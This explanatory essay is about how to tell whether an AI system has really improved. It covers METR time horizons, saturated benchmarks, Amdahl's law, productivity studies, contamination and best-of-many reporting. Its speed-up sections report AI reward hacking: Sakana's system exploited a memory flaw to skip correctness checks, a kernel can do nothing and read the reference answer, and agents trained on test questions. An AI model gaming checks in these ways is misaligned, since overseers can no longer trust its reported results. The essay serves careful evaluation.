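METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to measure it. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays experts to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

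$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model with human time in place of difficulty and an adjustable slope. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours measure how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

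The time a task takes people is a rough guide to how difficult it is for an AI agent. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If task length alone determined difficulty, the results should have been mixed on nearly all of them. Repeating the same tasks therefore does little to make the estimate more precise, and METR needs more tasks.

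The test suite needs tasks that the agent fails. Suppose an agent solves 90% of four-hour tasks and 80% of sixteen-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. The curve through these two points reaches 50% at 171 hours. If the suite has 20 sixteen-hour tasks and the agent had solved one fewer, its success rate on them would be 75% and the curve would reach 50% at 64 hours.

METR ran into this problem in 2026. In January it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in that round, had a time horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The next Opus model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that its estimated horizon of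 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement was off. David Rein of METR also called the measurement "extremely noisy". On 8 May METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Changing the tasks also changes readings lower on the scale. When METR switched to the January suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The engineer should therefore compare old and new versions only on the same suite.

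A gain measured on a single suite is more reliable than either of the two measurements it compares. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to account for uncertainty in the human task times. If the people who did the tasks were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the time in which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged. ErnestScribbler mentions one bias that could still affect the doubling time, which the public data can't settle. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks would seem shorter than they are.

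Some critics object to the tasks themselves. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares benchmark horizons with what AI companies have published about their internal work. He estimates that AI reaches 80% success only on tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An extrapolation from METR's data and a composite index of many benchmarks gives figures 33 and 41 times longer.

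Part of that gap is expected, because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. That remainder is a strong reason not to treat a horizon as a measure of how much real work an AI can do, but a weaker reason not to use it to compare two versions of one system, since a scale in the wrong units can still register a gain. But Naam argues that horizons on real work are also growing more slowly. If so, the gain on the benchmark would also be larger than the gain on real work.

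Real work leaves room to measure further gains because nobody has come near its ceiling. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, which is in the range where a test is most sensitive under the Rasch model. But this isn't a fixed test, because researchers decide which jobs to hand over. OpenAI's success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves its models, so the average would rise if researchers handed over more monitoring, even with no change in the agents. A real gain could also disappear from the figures if researchers gave better agents harder jobs.

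### Writing harder items

The obvious way to raise a test's low ceiling is to add harder items. METR saw the need early. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In November, METR published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended.

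Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is two and a half times the task length at which the old suite's measurements became unreliable. Adding longer tasks has therefore raised the test's ceiling, at least for work that a program can score. But the lengths of the added tasks seem to be largely estimates, and uncertainty about how long tasks take people was already the main weakness of the old horizons.

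Measuring those times would be expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR study, which assumed that skilled work costs $150 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a forty-hour task costs $6,000, and three attempts at each of 30 such tasks cost $540,000. Since METR bases a task's length on successful attempts only, it would also have to pay for failed attempts that it couldn't use.

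Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such costs will keep climbing. In their model, an item's power to separate the best systems is

$$d=\phi(\theta-c)\,(1-z)$$

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far developers or their models already know the item or have trained for its format. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability, just as P(1 − P) is in the Rasch model. As c rises, fewer of a benchmark's items lie near the peak. The benchmark loses its value even if every key is right and nobody has leaked a question. Replacing the lost items means writing new ones of difficulty close to c, and fewer and fewer people can do that. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of an item rises ever more steeply with its difficulty.

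They add that whoever pays for a benchmark will spend too little on it, because regulators, customers and rival companies all benefit from a good test without paying for it. If a better test is worth $1 million in total and its maker can capture a fifth of that, the maker has no commercial reason to spend more than $200,000.

The argument about underinvestment is standard economics and seems right. Esposito and Zhang assume the steep rise in cost, so their model can't be evidence for it. That assumption is plausible for exam questions that need an expert to write and answer them. It looks weaker for tasks that are hard but easy to state, such as an unsolved problem in mathematics or a game against last year's best program.

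Harder tests may also not last long. Esposito and Zhang report that systems took eighteen months to pass the human score on SuperGLUE, the language-understanding test whose human scores mostly came from small samples. METR's January suite lasted 99 days before METR warned about measurements at its upper end. The two periods aren't directly comparable, since METR's suite still worked for weaker models, but a tester who takes a year to write a test can't count on it still being hard enough to register a gain when she finishes.

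The tester could instead choose a task with no maximum score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up a version that was already very fast. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimated that human work on the same problem costs roughly $2,500 for each 1%, which let it compare the agents with people on cost. But chance can produce gains this small. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to make progress at first, until METR checked and found that their gains were random noise. As the easy improvements run out, the tester needs more and more runs to detect the next one.

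Tasks that call for judgment also leave room for higher scores. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are good evidence of the models' present level. But a task on which every system scores zero can miss a gain, because a system could improve a great deal and still score zero. The items of difficulty 10 in the table have the same defect. Having the staff rank the failed designs would be better, because a less bad design would then get some credit. The staff would have to be good judges of such designs, though, and a weaker tester may not be.

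### Reading the answers that were right

If new items are slow and expensive to write, a tester might learn more from the old ones by reading the working as well as the score. Two students can both get full marks on an exam even if one found the right method immediately and the other tried three wrong ones first. A teacher who reads their working can guess which of them would do better on a harder exam.

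*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether this works for AI models. It uses transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did while working on an item, including its reasoning and tool use. To check whether transcripts from an exhausted test are still informative, the researchers simulated exhaustion on benchmarks that still had hard items left. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and counted an item as saturated if the three best models of one half-year all got it right. They then tried to predict how able the next half-year's models were, using only those models' correct transcripts on the saturated items. They treated ability estimates from item response theory, based on the harder items they had set aside, as the true values. The main experiment covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, on benchmarks in science,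 mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The best method had an AI judge compare two transcripts at a time and decide which showed more ability. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones. Asking the judge to score each transcript by itself did much worse, with an error of 1.01. So did statistical measures such as transcript length (0.86), which suggests that the judge was responding to more than style.

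The paper describes this as reducing the error by a factor of 5.3, but that figure uses squared error, which exaggerates the improvement. In units of ability, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.3. The baseline was also easy to beat, since it assumes that models do not improve from one half-year to the next. A tester who assumed that progress would continue at its usual pace might have beaten it without reading anything. Still, an error of half a unit would be small enough to detect the two-unit gain in the engineer's example, which the easy test could not detect.

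The results were strongest in subjects where models use tools to work through a problem. The error fell from 2.14 to 0.14 in coding and from 1.39 to 0.26 in cybersecurity. It also fell in science and mathematics, but that improvement could be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the exercise on earlier periods in those two subjects, the judge did no better than the baseline in four out of ten cases.

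Outside testers also have a harder task because companies usually hide their models' reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error became three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. They also tested the method in coding on six commercial models with hidden reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge still beat the baseline on all six, so a tester who sees only the model's actions and messages can learn something.

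The judge's error stayed about the same however far a new model was ahead of the best older one, which is encouraging for anyone who has to measure a system beyond the range of her test. But the method failed on a new kind of model. Among the releases of early 2025, the judge had to rate reasoning models for the first time, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On mathematics, its error was 0.24 for ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It rated the reasoning models between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low, which is more than the whole gain in the engineer's example. Deleting the reasoning still left an error of 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was only part of the problem.

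The judge had learned to recognize ability from models that worked in the old way. A system that has rewritten its own code may well work differently, and the engineer would then have no suitable older transcripts to compare it with.

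## Why a speed-up on a simple task may not mean a broad gain

The engineer still has one result that she timed herself. The new version solves a sudoku in one second that took the old version fifty. At least six changes could have produced this speed-up, and only one is the broad improvement that the system announced. She can tell most of them apart without reading the revised code, by changing the puzzle or the machine and timing the system again.

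| Possible cause | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| More hardware, or many copies working at once | The speed-up shrinks or disappears with one copy on the old machine |
| Stored answers | New puzzles take as long as they used to |
| A better method for sudoku only | New sudokus are fast, but other kinds of puzzle are not |
| Less checking | Errors become more common, especially on unusual puzzles |
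| A fault in the timing or the answer check | An independent clock or check gives a different result |
| A general improvement | Unrelated tasks improve too, on the same machine |

The speed-up may come from stored answers, because she gave both versions the same newspaper puzzle. She can rule out simple copying by swapping digits, for example changing every 1 to a 2 and every 2 to a 1. The new puzzle is exactly as hard as the old one, but a list of old answers won't contain its solution.

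A speed-up that comes from less checking is harder to notice. Perhaps the old version found the solution in one second and spent the other forty-nine checking that there wasn't another. If the revision removed that step, the new version would still solve every puzzle in the newspaper, because those puzzles have only one solution. The engineer could test for this by deleting printed numbers until a puzzle has two solutions and seeing whether each version reports this.

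When a speed-up has several causes, their effects multiply. Chips five times faster and a method that needs a tenth of the steps would together give a fiftyfold speed-up. The new version would then take five seconds on the old machine, and she would still have to explain a tenfold speed-up.

### Speed-ups from a faulty evaluation

Professional developers have announced results that depended on a faulty test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on graphics processors, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had made one operation up to 381 times faster than the standard software and another up to 147 times faster. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

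Outsiders tried to confirm the speed-ups Sakana AI had claimed and couldn't. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the code that scored it, which sometimes let it skip the correctness check.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the set of tasks that Sakana had used, lists common tricks of this kind. In one, the kernel does nothing. Suppose the evaluation code first runs the standard software to get the correct answer, then runs the new kernel and compares the two outputs. If the code reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer, the outputs match and the kernel gets credit for an enormous speed-up.

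Someone who can't write kernels could still catch this by filling the memory with random numbers before each run. They could also compare the claimed time with a physical limit. If a kernel must read 3 gigabytes of input and the processor can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, a correct run takes at least a thousandth of a second. If the claimed time is a ten-thousandth of a second, some of the work didn't happen.

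The gap between 381 and 1.34 was itself a warning. A single false result of 381 raises the average over 250 tasks by about 1.5 but hardly changes the median, so the median was the better guide to what the system could do. But the median came from the same evaluation code, so it would also be wrong if the exploit was common.

### The fifty-twofold result

Even a correctly measured speed-up can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates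 that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

The 52-fold speed-up is in the code that Claude wrote, not in Claude itself. It is evidence for a level claim, since the newer model is clearly better at this task, but how much better depends on the scale. The ratio of the two speed-ups, 52 and 3, is about 17. But if the code originally took 100 minutes, Opus 4 saved 67 of them and Mythos Preview saved 98, about 1.5 times as many. If we instead count how often each model halved the running time, we get 1.6 halvings for Opus 4 and 5.7 for Mythos Preview, or 3.6 times as many. The test gives no reason to treat any one of these ratios as the ratio of the two models' abilities.

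Anthropic similarly warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that nobody should read it as a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparisons between models and with a human more informative. The comparison between models seems sound, because they all do the same task. The human comparison is weaker, because it covers only a fourfold speed-up and doesn't show how far a person would get in a week.

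### Amdahl's law

Even if the 52-fold speed-up carried over to a step in a real project, its effect on the whole project would depend on how much of the total time that step used to take. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and it applies to any job that consists of steps.

Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let p be the share that goes to the step that becomes s times faster. The other steps still take 1 − p. The faster step now takes p/s. The new total is the sum of the two, and the overall speed-up S is the old total divided by the new one:

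$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If the step took 10% of the total time, a 52-fold speed-up leaves 0.9 + 0.1/52 = 0.902 of the original time, so the whole job becomes 1.11 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for three illustrative shares, which are not estimates of Anthropic's work.

| Step's share of the work | Step 3 times faster | Step 52 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
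| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 8.52 | 10.00 |

If a step originally takes 10% of a job's time, going from a threefold to a 52-fold speed-up of that step makes the whole job less than 4% faster. Speeding up the same step further also helps less and less. If the step originally takes 50% of the time, it takes less than 2% of the remaining time once it is 52 times faster, so even removing it would make the job only about 2% faster.

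To use the formula, a tester needs to know p, which she can learn without being able to do the work herself. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies track how their researchers divide their time. They split AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering. Faster coding does little for a researcher who is waiting for a long experiment to finish or doesn't know which experiment to run.

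Amdahl's law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, which may be too optimistic. Anthropic reports that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became a bottleneck. If each change now waits longer for a reviewer, the company gains less than the formula predicts.

### From more code to finished software

Two field studies from 2026 tracked this loss through the steps from writing code to delivering it. The larger, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers recorded when each developer adopted an AI tool and compared that developer with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids a comparison with people who might be using AI privately.

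After developers adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of related changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests (requests for colleagues to review a change and add it to the project). They worked on 1.5 times as many projects but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

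Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the data fit an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage where both count equally, the model comes down to

$$y=\left(\frac{x^{-3}+h^{-3}}{2}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where x is the AI's contribution, h is human effort and y is the result. All three start at 1. Doubling x alone raises y by 21%, and making x unlimited raises it by only 26%. This limit is tighter than the twofold one that Amdahl's law gives for a step that took half the time. Amdahl's law lets people spend the time they save on the slow steps, while h stays fixed here.

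The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and people may start using a tool when they have a lot to build. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching on the previous 12 weeks of activity. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check that the method doesn't show gains where there are none. A more serious problem for a tester is that releases vary in size. If each release now contains more features, a 30% rise in the number of releases understates the gain.

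Usage figures give some evidence of software quality, because people presumably use better software more. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in use of new apps in their first three months. Either many of the additional apps are poor or users haven't found them yet, and the data can't separate the two. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

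*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI, and gave them unlimited access to commercial tools. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and removed company-wide trends by comparing them with developers whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

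The company came close to doubling in the tenth month. When a developer started using AI, their pull requests rose by about 12%, and the number kept rising with experience. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated review eventually covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

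Part of the speed-up may therefore have come from less checking. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring, though people who review less closely may also notice fewer faults. He and his colleagues measured pull requests, not finished products, so their study can't show how much of the doubling reached customers. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case.

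Some evidence suggests no gain even at the start of the chain. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in commits when open-source projects adopted AI, and a downward trend afterwards that was not statistically significant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the GitHub study, which followed developers rather than projects. A developer who makes more commits but spreads them over 50% more projects could be adding no more to each project than before.

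### When a narrow speed-up does matter

A speed-up on a single task can still be very important if the rest of the work has to wait for that task. Suppose a research team can test only one idea a day because each training run takes twelve hours. If runs become 52 times faster, each takes about 14 minutes, and the team can test dozens of ideas a day. In Amdahl's law, this is a case where p, the share of the original time spent on the task, is close to 1. If p is 99%, the same speed-up makes the whole job 34 times faster.

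Speed can also turn into ability by paying for more attempts. If a system has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, 52 tries in the time of one give it a chance of

$$1-0.98^{52}=65\%$$

An observer who saw only the final answers would correctly conclude that the system could now solve problems it used to fail. But extra attempts help only if the system can recognise the right answer among them, as it can with a sudoku and often can't with a business plan. The attempts also have to differ, because if they all fail for the same reason, making more of them doesn't help.

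In one example from real research, Anthropic asked Claude-powered agents to find ways for a weaker model to train a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic explains on its research blog that the agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. This makes it hard to tell how much of their lead came from better ideas and how much from more tries. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

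A sceptic who dismisses every narrow speed-up would therefore be wrong about some of the most important ones. But the sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that the task was the bottleneck, or that the additional attempts produced better results on something else.

### Sudden jumps from gradual improvement

Repeated attempts are one reason why a modest change can have a large effect on the score. Another is that many tasks consist of a long series of steps. If a system gets each step right with probability a, errors are independent, and one error ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is

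$$P=a^n$$

On a 50-step task, a system that gets 90% of its steps right succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 60% of the time. A tester who saw only the first and last results might think the system had suddenly acquired a new ability, even if its per-step accuracy had risen smoothly.

The change still matters. Going from 90% to 99% success on each step means the system makes a tenth of the errors, and the number of steps it can complete half the time rises from between six and seven to 69. This makes the new version useful to anyone who needs a 50-step job done, which the old one wasn't. But it doesn't show that the system has changed in kind, or that it would improve as dramatically on one-step tasks.

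The argument that sudden jumps can come from scoring goes back to *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Earlier researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly once models reached a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that most of these jumps occurred under all-or-nothing scoring. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the same models improved smoothly with size.

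Critics replied that people who ask for a sum usually want the right answer, so a smooth rise in nearly right answers may not matter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) raised a more direct objection by reporting that, on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error in training fell below a certain value. This threshold remained under smoother scoring. The choice of scoring therefore explains many jumps, but probably not all.

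To find out which kind she has, the tester can give partial credit. If the old version already got most steps right, the underlying improvement was probably gradual. But she may struggle to grade the steps of a task she can't do herself. It is simpler to vary the number of steps while keeping the kind of step the same. A system with 90% accuracy per step should complete five-step tasks 59% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy should complete them 95% of the time. The gap between the versions should therefore be much smaller on short tasks, at 9 percentage points for one step compared with 36 for five. These estimates are approximate, since a system that corrects its own errors will do better on long tasks than this calculation suggests.

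### What speed and practice mean in people

Tests on people give some support to the idea that a faster puzzle-solver is more intelligent. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, reviewed 172 studies that compared intelligence scores with speed on simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. The average correlation was about −0.24, negative because people with higher scores tended to take less time.

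A correlation of that size accounts for about 6% of the variation in test scores. If we know only that someone is faster than five in six people at such a task (one standard deviation above the mean), the best guess for their IQ is about 104, compared with an average of 100. The correlation also comes from comparing different people, so it can't show that someone who gets faster also becomes more intelligent.

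People who take an intelligence test twice usually score higher the second time. *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 studies of such gains, with 26,990 participants in total. An intelligence test has several parts, and psychologists can estimate how strongly each part reflects general ability, or g, which explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The parts that reflected g most strongly showed the smallest gains. After corrections for measurement problems, the correlation between how strongly a part reflected g and how much scores on it rose was −1.00, the lowest possible value. The paper concludes that the gains were in skills specific to the test and not in general ability.

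The −1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing the parts of a test with one another, depends heavily on the corrections, and doesn't directly measure whether anyone's general ability changed. Still, the conclusion fits the common experience that practicing crosswords mainly makes people better at crosswords.

Neither result transfers directly to machines. Human brains have broadly the same design, so a small difference in speed may reflect something that also affects reasoning. Machines differ far more in design. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, and a company can double a program's speed by buying better chips. Repeating a test changes little else about a person's mind, but a system that rewrites its code or retrains its model could change everything at once, so its gain could be much broader than a practice effect. It could also be narrower,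 if the system only stored the answers. The human studies are a good reason not to assume that a speed-up is general, but the engineer can't use them to determine whether hers is.

### A panel of near and far tasks

The tester can check whether a speed-up reflects a general improvement by testing both versions of the system on held-out tasks, some similar to the one that improved and others very different. Stored answers help with none of these tasks, and a better method for one task helps only with the similar ones. A general improvement should help with both kinds. She also has to give both versions the same amount of computation, because extra hardware could otherwise look like a general improvement. Giving them equal wall-clock time isn't enough, since fifty machines can do in one second what would take one machine fifty seconds.

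The company Weco AI ran a test along these lines on AIDE², a system that revises its own code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIDE² works on an AI research agent, which tries to improve a piece of code until it scores well on some measure. AIDE² rewrites the agent's harness, the software around the model that controls what the agent tries next and what it keeps in memory. It then runs the rewritten agent on a set of research tasks and keeps the rewrite if the results beat the previous best.

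The test had two safeguards. First, each agent had a fixed budget in dollars per task, which covered both the model and the cost of running its code, and all the agents used the same model, so a better result couldn't come from a larger budget or a newer model. Second, the agents saw one set of scores while they worked, but Weco graded them on data they never saw.

Over eight days the system produced 99 rewrites, of which it accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final grade is probably somewhat too high, because the top scorer among a hundred noisy results tends to owe part of its score to luck. One change also fixed a scoring script that crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed, which may have raised the grade without improving the agent's research.

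The outside benchmarks avoid both problems because they weren't used to choose the rewrites. Three were similar to the original tasks: programming contests, machine-learning competitions and work on realistic research code. The fourth was very different, and required the agent to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting program. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On the weather task, it found nearly the same improvement in each of three runs, while the starting agent and the human-built one got comparable results in at most one.

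This is good evidence that the gain wasn't specific to the tasks used for selection. Some of the benchmarks are public, and the model may have seen their problems in training, but this is unlikely to explain the differences between the agents, because they all used that model. The evidence that the gain is broad is weaker, because the far part of the panel was a single task. Running it three times shows that the result is repeatable, but it doesn't show that other unfamiliar tasks would improve as well. If the new agent were better on only half of all such tasks, a panel with one of them would still show a gain half the time. The weather task was also less remote than it sounds. Its subject was new, but the agent again had to improve code against a numerical score. None of the four benchmarks tested whether the agent had become better at, say, choosing a research question.

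Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether speed-ups on a small task carry over to a larger one. They had agents write faster kernels, as Sakana's system did, and then put the kernels into complete training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking when the gain on the isolated test didn't carry over. The rate fell from 55% (about 21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (about 12) for the final one. The human-built agent's rate was 39% (about 15), too close to the final agent's to tell the two apart. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a company blog post about Weco's first announcement in July, gives 63%, 34% and 42% for the starting, final and human-built agents. The direction is the same, but a tester shouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

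Calling the process "recursive" implies that the improved agent is also better at improving agents. Weco tested this by having an agent from the middle of the run direct new rounds of rewriting and comparing it with the human-built agent in the same role, with three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The panel supports the claim that AIDE² built a better research agent, but it is still unclear whether that agent would build the next one faster.

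For the puzzle-solver, a panel could be quite easy to put together. The engineer could generate new sudokus, some with larger grids, and add a different number puzzle and a school timetable, which also requires fitting things together under rules. For less similar tasks, she could include geometry problems with known answers and questions about a contract that a colleague has already read. She would run both versions on the old machine with the same limit on processor time. If the new version is faster on every sudoku but no better at anything else, the revision improved only its method for solving sudokus. If it also does better on the timetable, the revision probably improved how it searches through combinations, which would be useful in many jobs but wouldn't help it answer questions about the contract.

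## Ruling out scores that ability did not produce

If the new version does better on the engineer's geometry problems and contract questions as well as on the sudokus, this is good evidence of a broad gain only if the scores are sound. A score can rise because the system had seen the questions before, someone reported only the best of many runs, the system cheated, or it ran in better software. A score can also be too low, and if the old version did worse than it could, the new one will look improved when it isn't.

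### Questions the system has seen before

Contamination means that a system's training data included test items or close copies of them. The system can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Public benchmarks are especially prone to contamination because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and people post and discuss the questions online.

The usual check is to write new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops. For example, if the engineer took her 100 geometry problems from a published collection, she could have a colleague write 100 new ones.

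| | Published problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60% | 55% |
| New version | 90% | 70% |

The old version scores five points lower on the new problems than on the published ones. If it had seen neither set, the new problems are probably a little harder. The new version scores 20 points lower, which is more than the extra difficulty explains. Its gain over the old version is 30 points on the published problems but 15 on the new ones, so about half of the apparent gain remains. With 100 problems, 15 points is a little over two standard errors, so the tester would want more problems before relying on that gain.

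The drop also understates how much the system memorised. Without any memorising, the new version would have scored about 75% on the published problems, since they are five points easier. If it memorised a share m of them and always gets those right, then

$$m+0.75\,(1-m)=0.9$$

and m is 60%. Most of the memorised problems were ones it could have solved anyway, so memorising 60% of the set raised the score by only 15 points. The system did improve, though, and a tester who threw out the whole claim because of the contamination would be wrong.

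A drop is hard to interpret without a comparison like the old version's five points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, under the official test conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the main benchmark. The main benchmark uses games that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, does not publish. Sol may have benefited from seeing public games in training, or the public games may be easier. Giving both sets to people who have seen neither would help to distinguish these explanations.

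A weaker tester may not be able to write new problems at the system's level, but she can rewrite old ones. If she only changes the wording, the answer stays the same, so she doesn't have to solve anything. A lower score on the reworded problems suggests that the system relied on the exact text. If the score doesn't drop, the system may still have recognised the problem and recalled its answer. Changing the numbers is a better test, but someone has to work out the new answers, and a changed number can make a hard problem trivial or impossible.

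She can also use material that is newer than the training data. OpenAI mentions a demonstration by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after Sol's training data ends, so Sol can't have memorised the challenge. But the game is a sequel, and Sol may have read a great deal about the first one, so the kind of task was familiar.

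With agents, contamination can also happen during the test. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay surveying research on self-improving systems, describes PostTrainBench, in which agents had to improve a language model by training it further. Some trained it on the test questions, and others skipped the training and downloaded an already tuned model. The essay also describes HarnessX, a system that rewrites the software around a model and reports an average gain of 14.5%. Its developers measured that gain on the same tasks they had used to guide the rewriting. Reusing tasks this way can inflate the result even if no answers leak, and without held-out tasks there is no way to tell by how much.

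### The best of many runs

Mollick's demonstration is also limited because one win doesn't show how often the model wins. A system with a 20% chance of success per run has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs, though on average it fails eight of them. A company that ran the old version once and the new version ten times, and reported only whether each had solved the task, would probably announce an improvement even if the two versions were identical.

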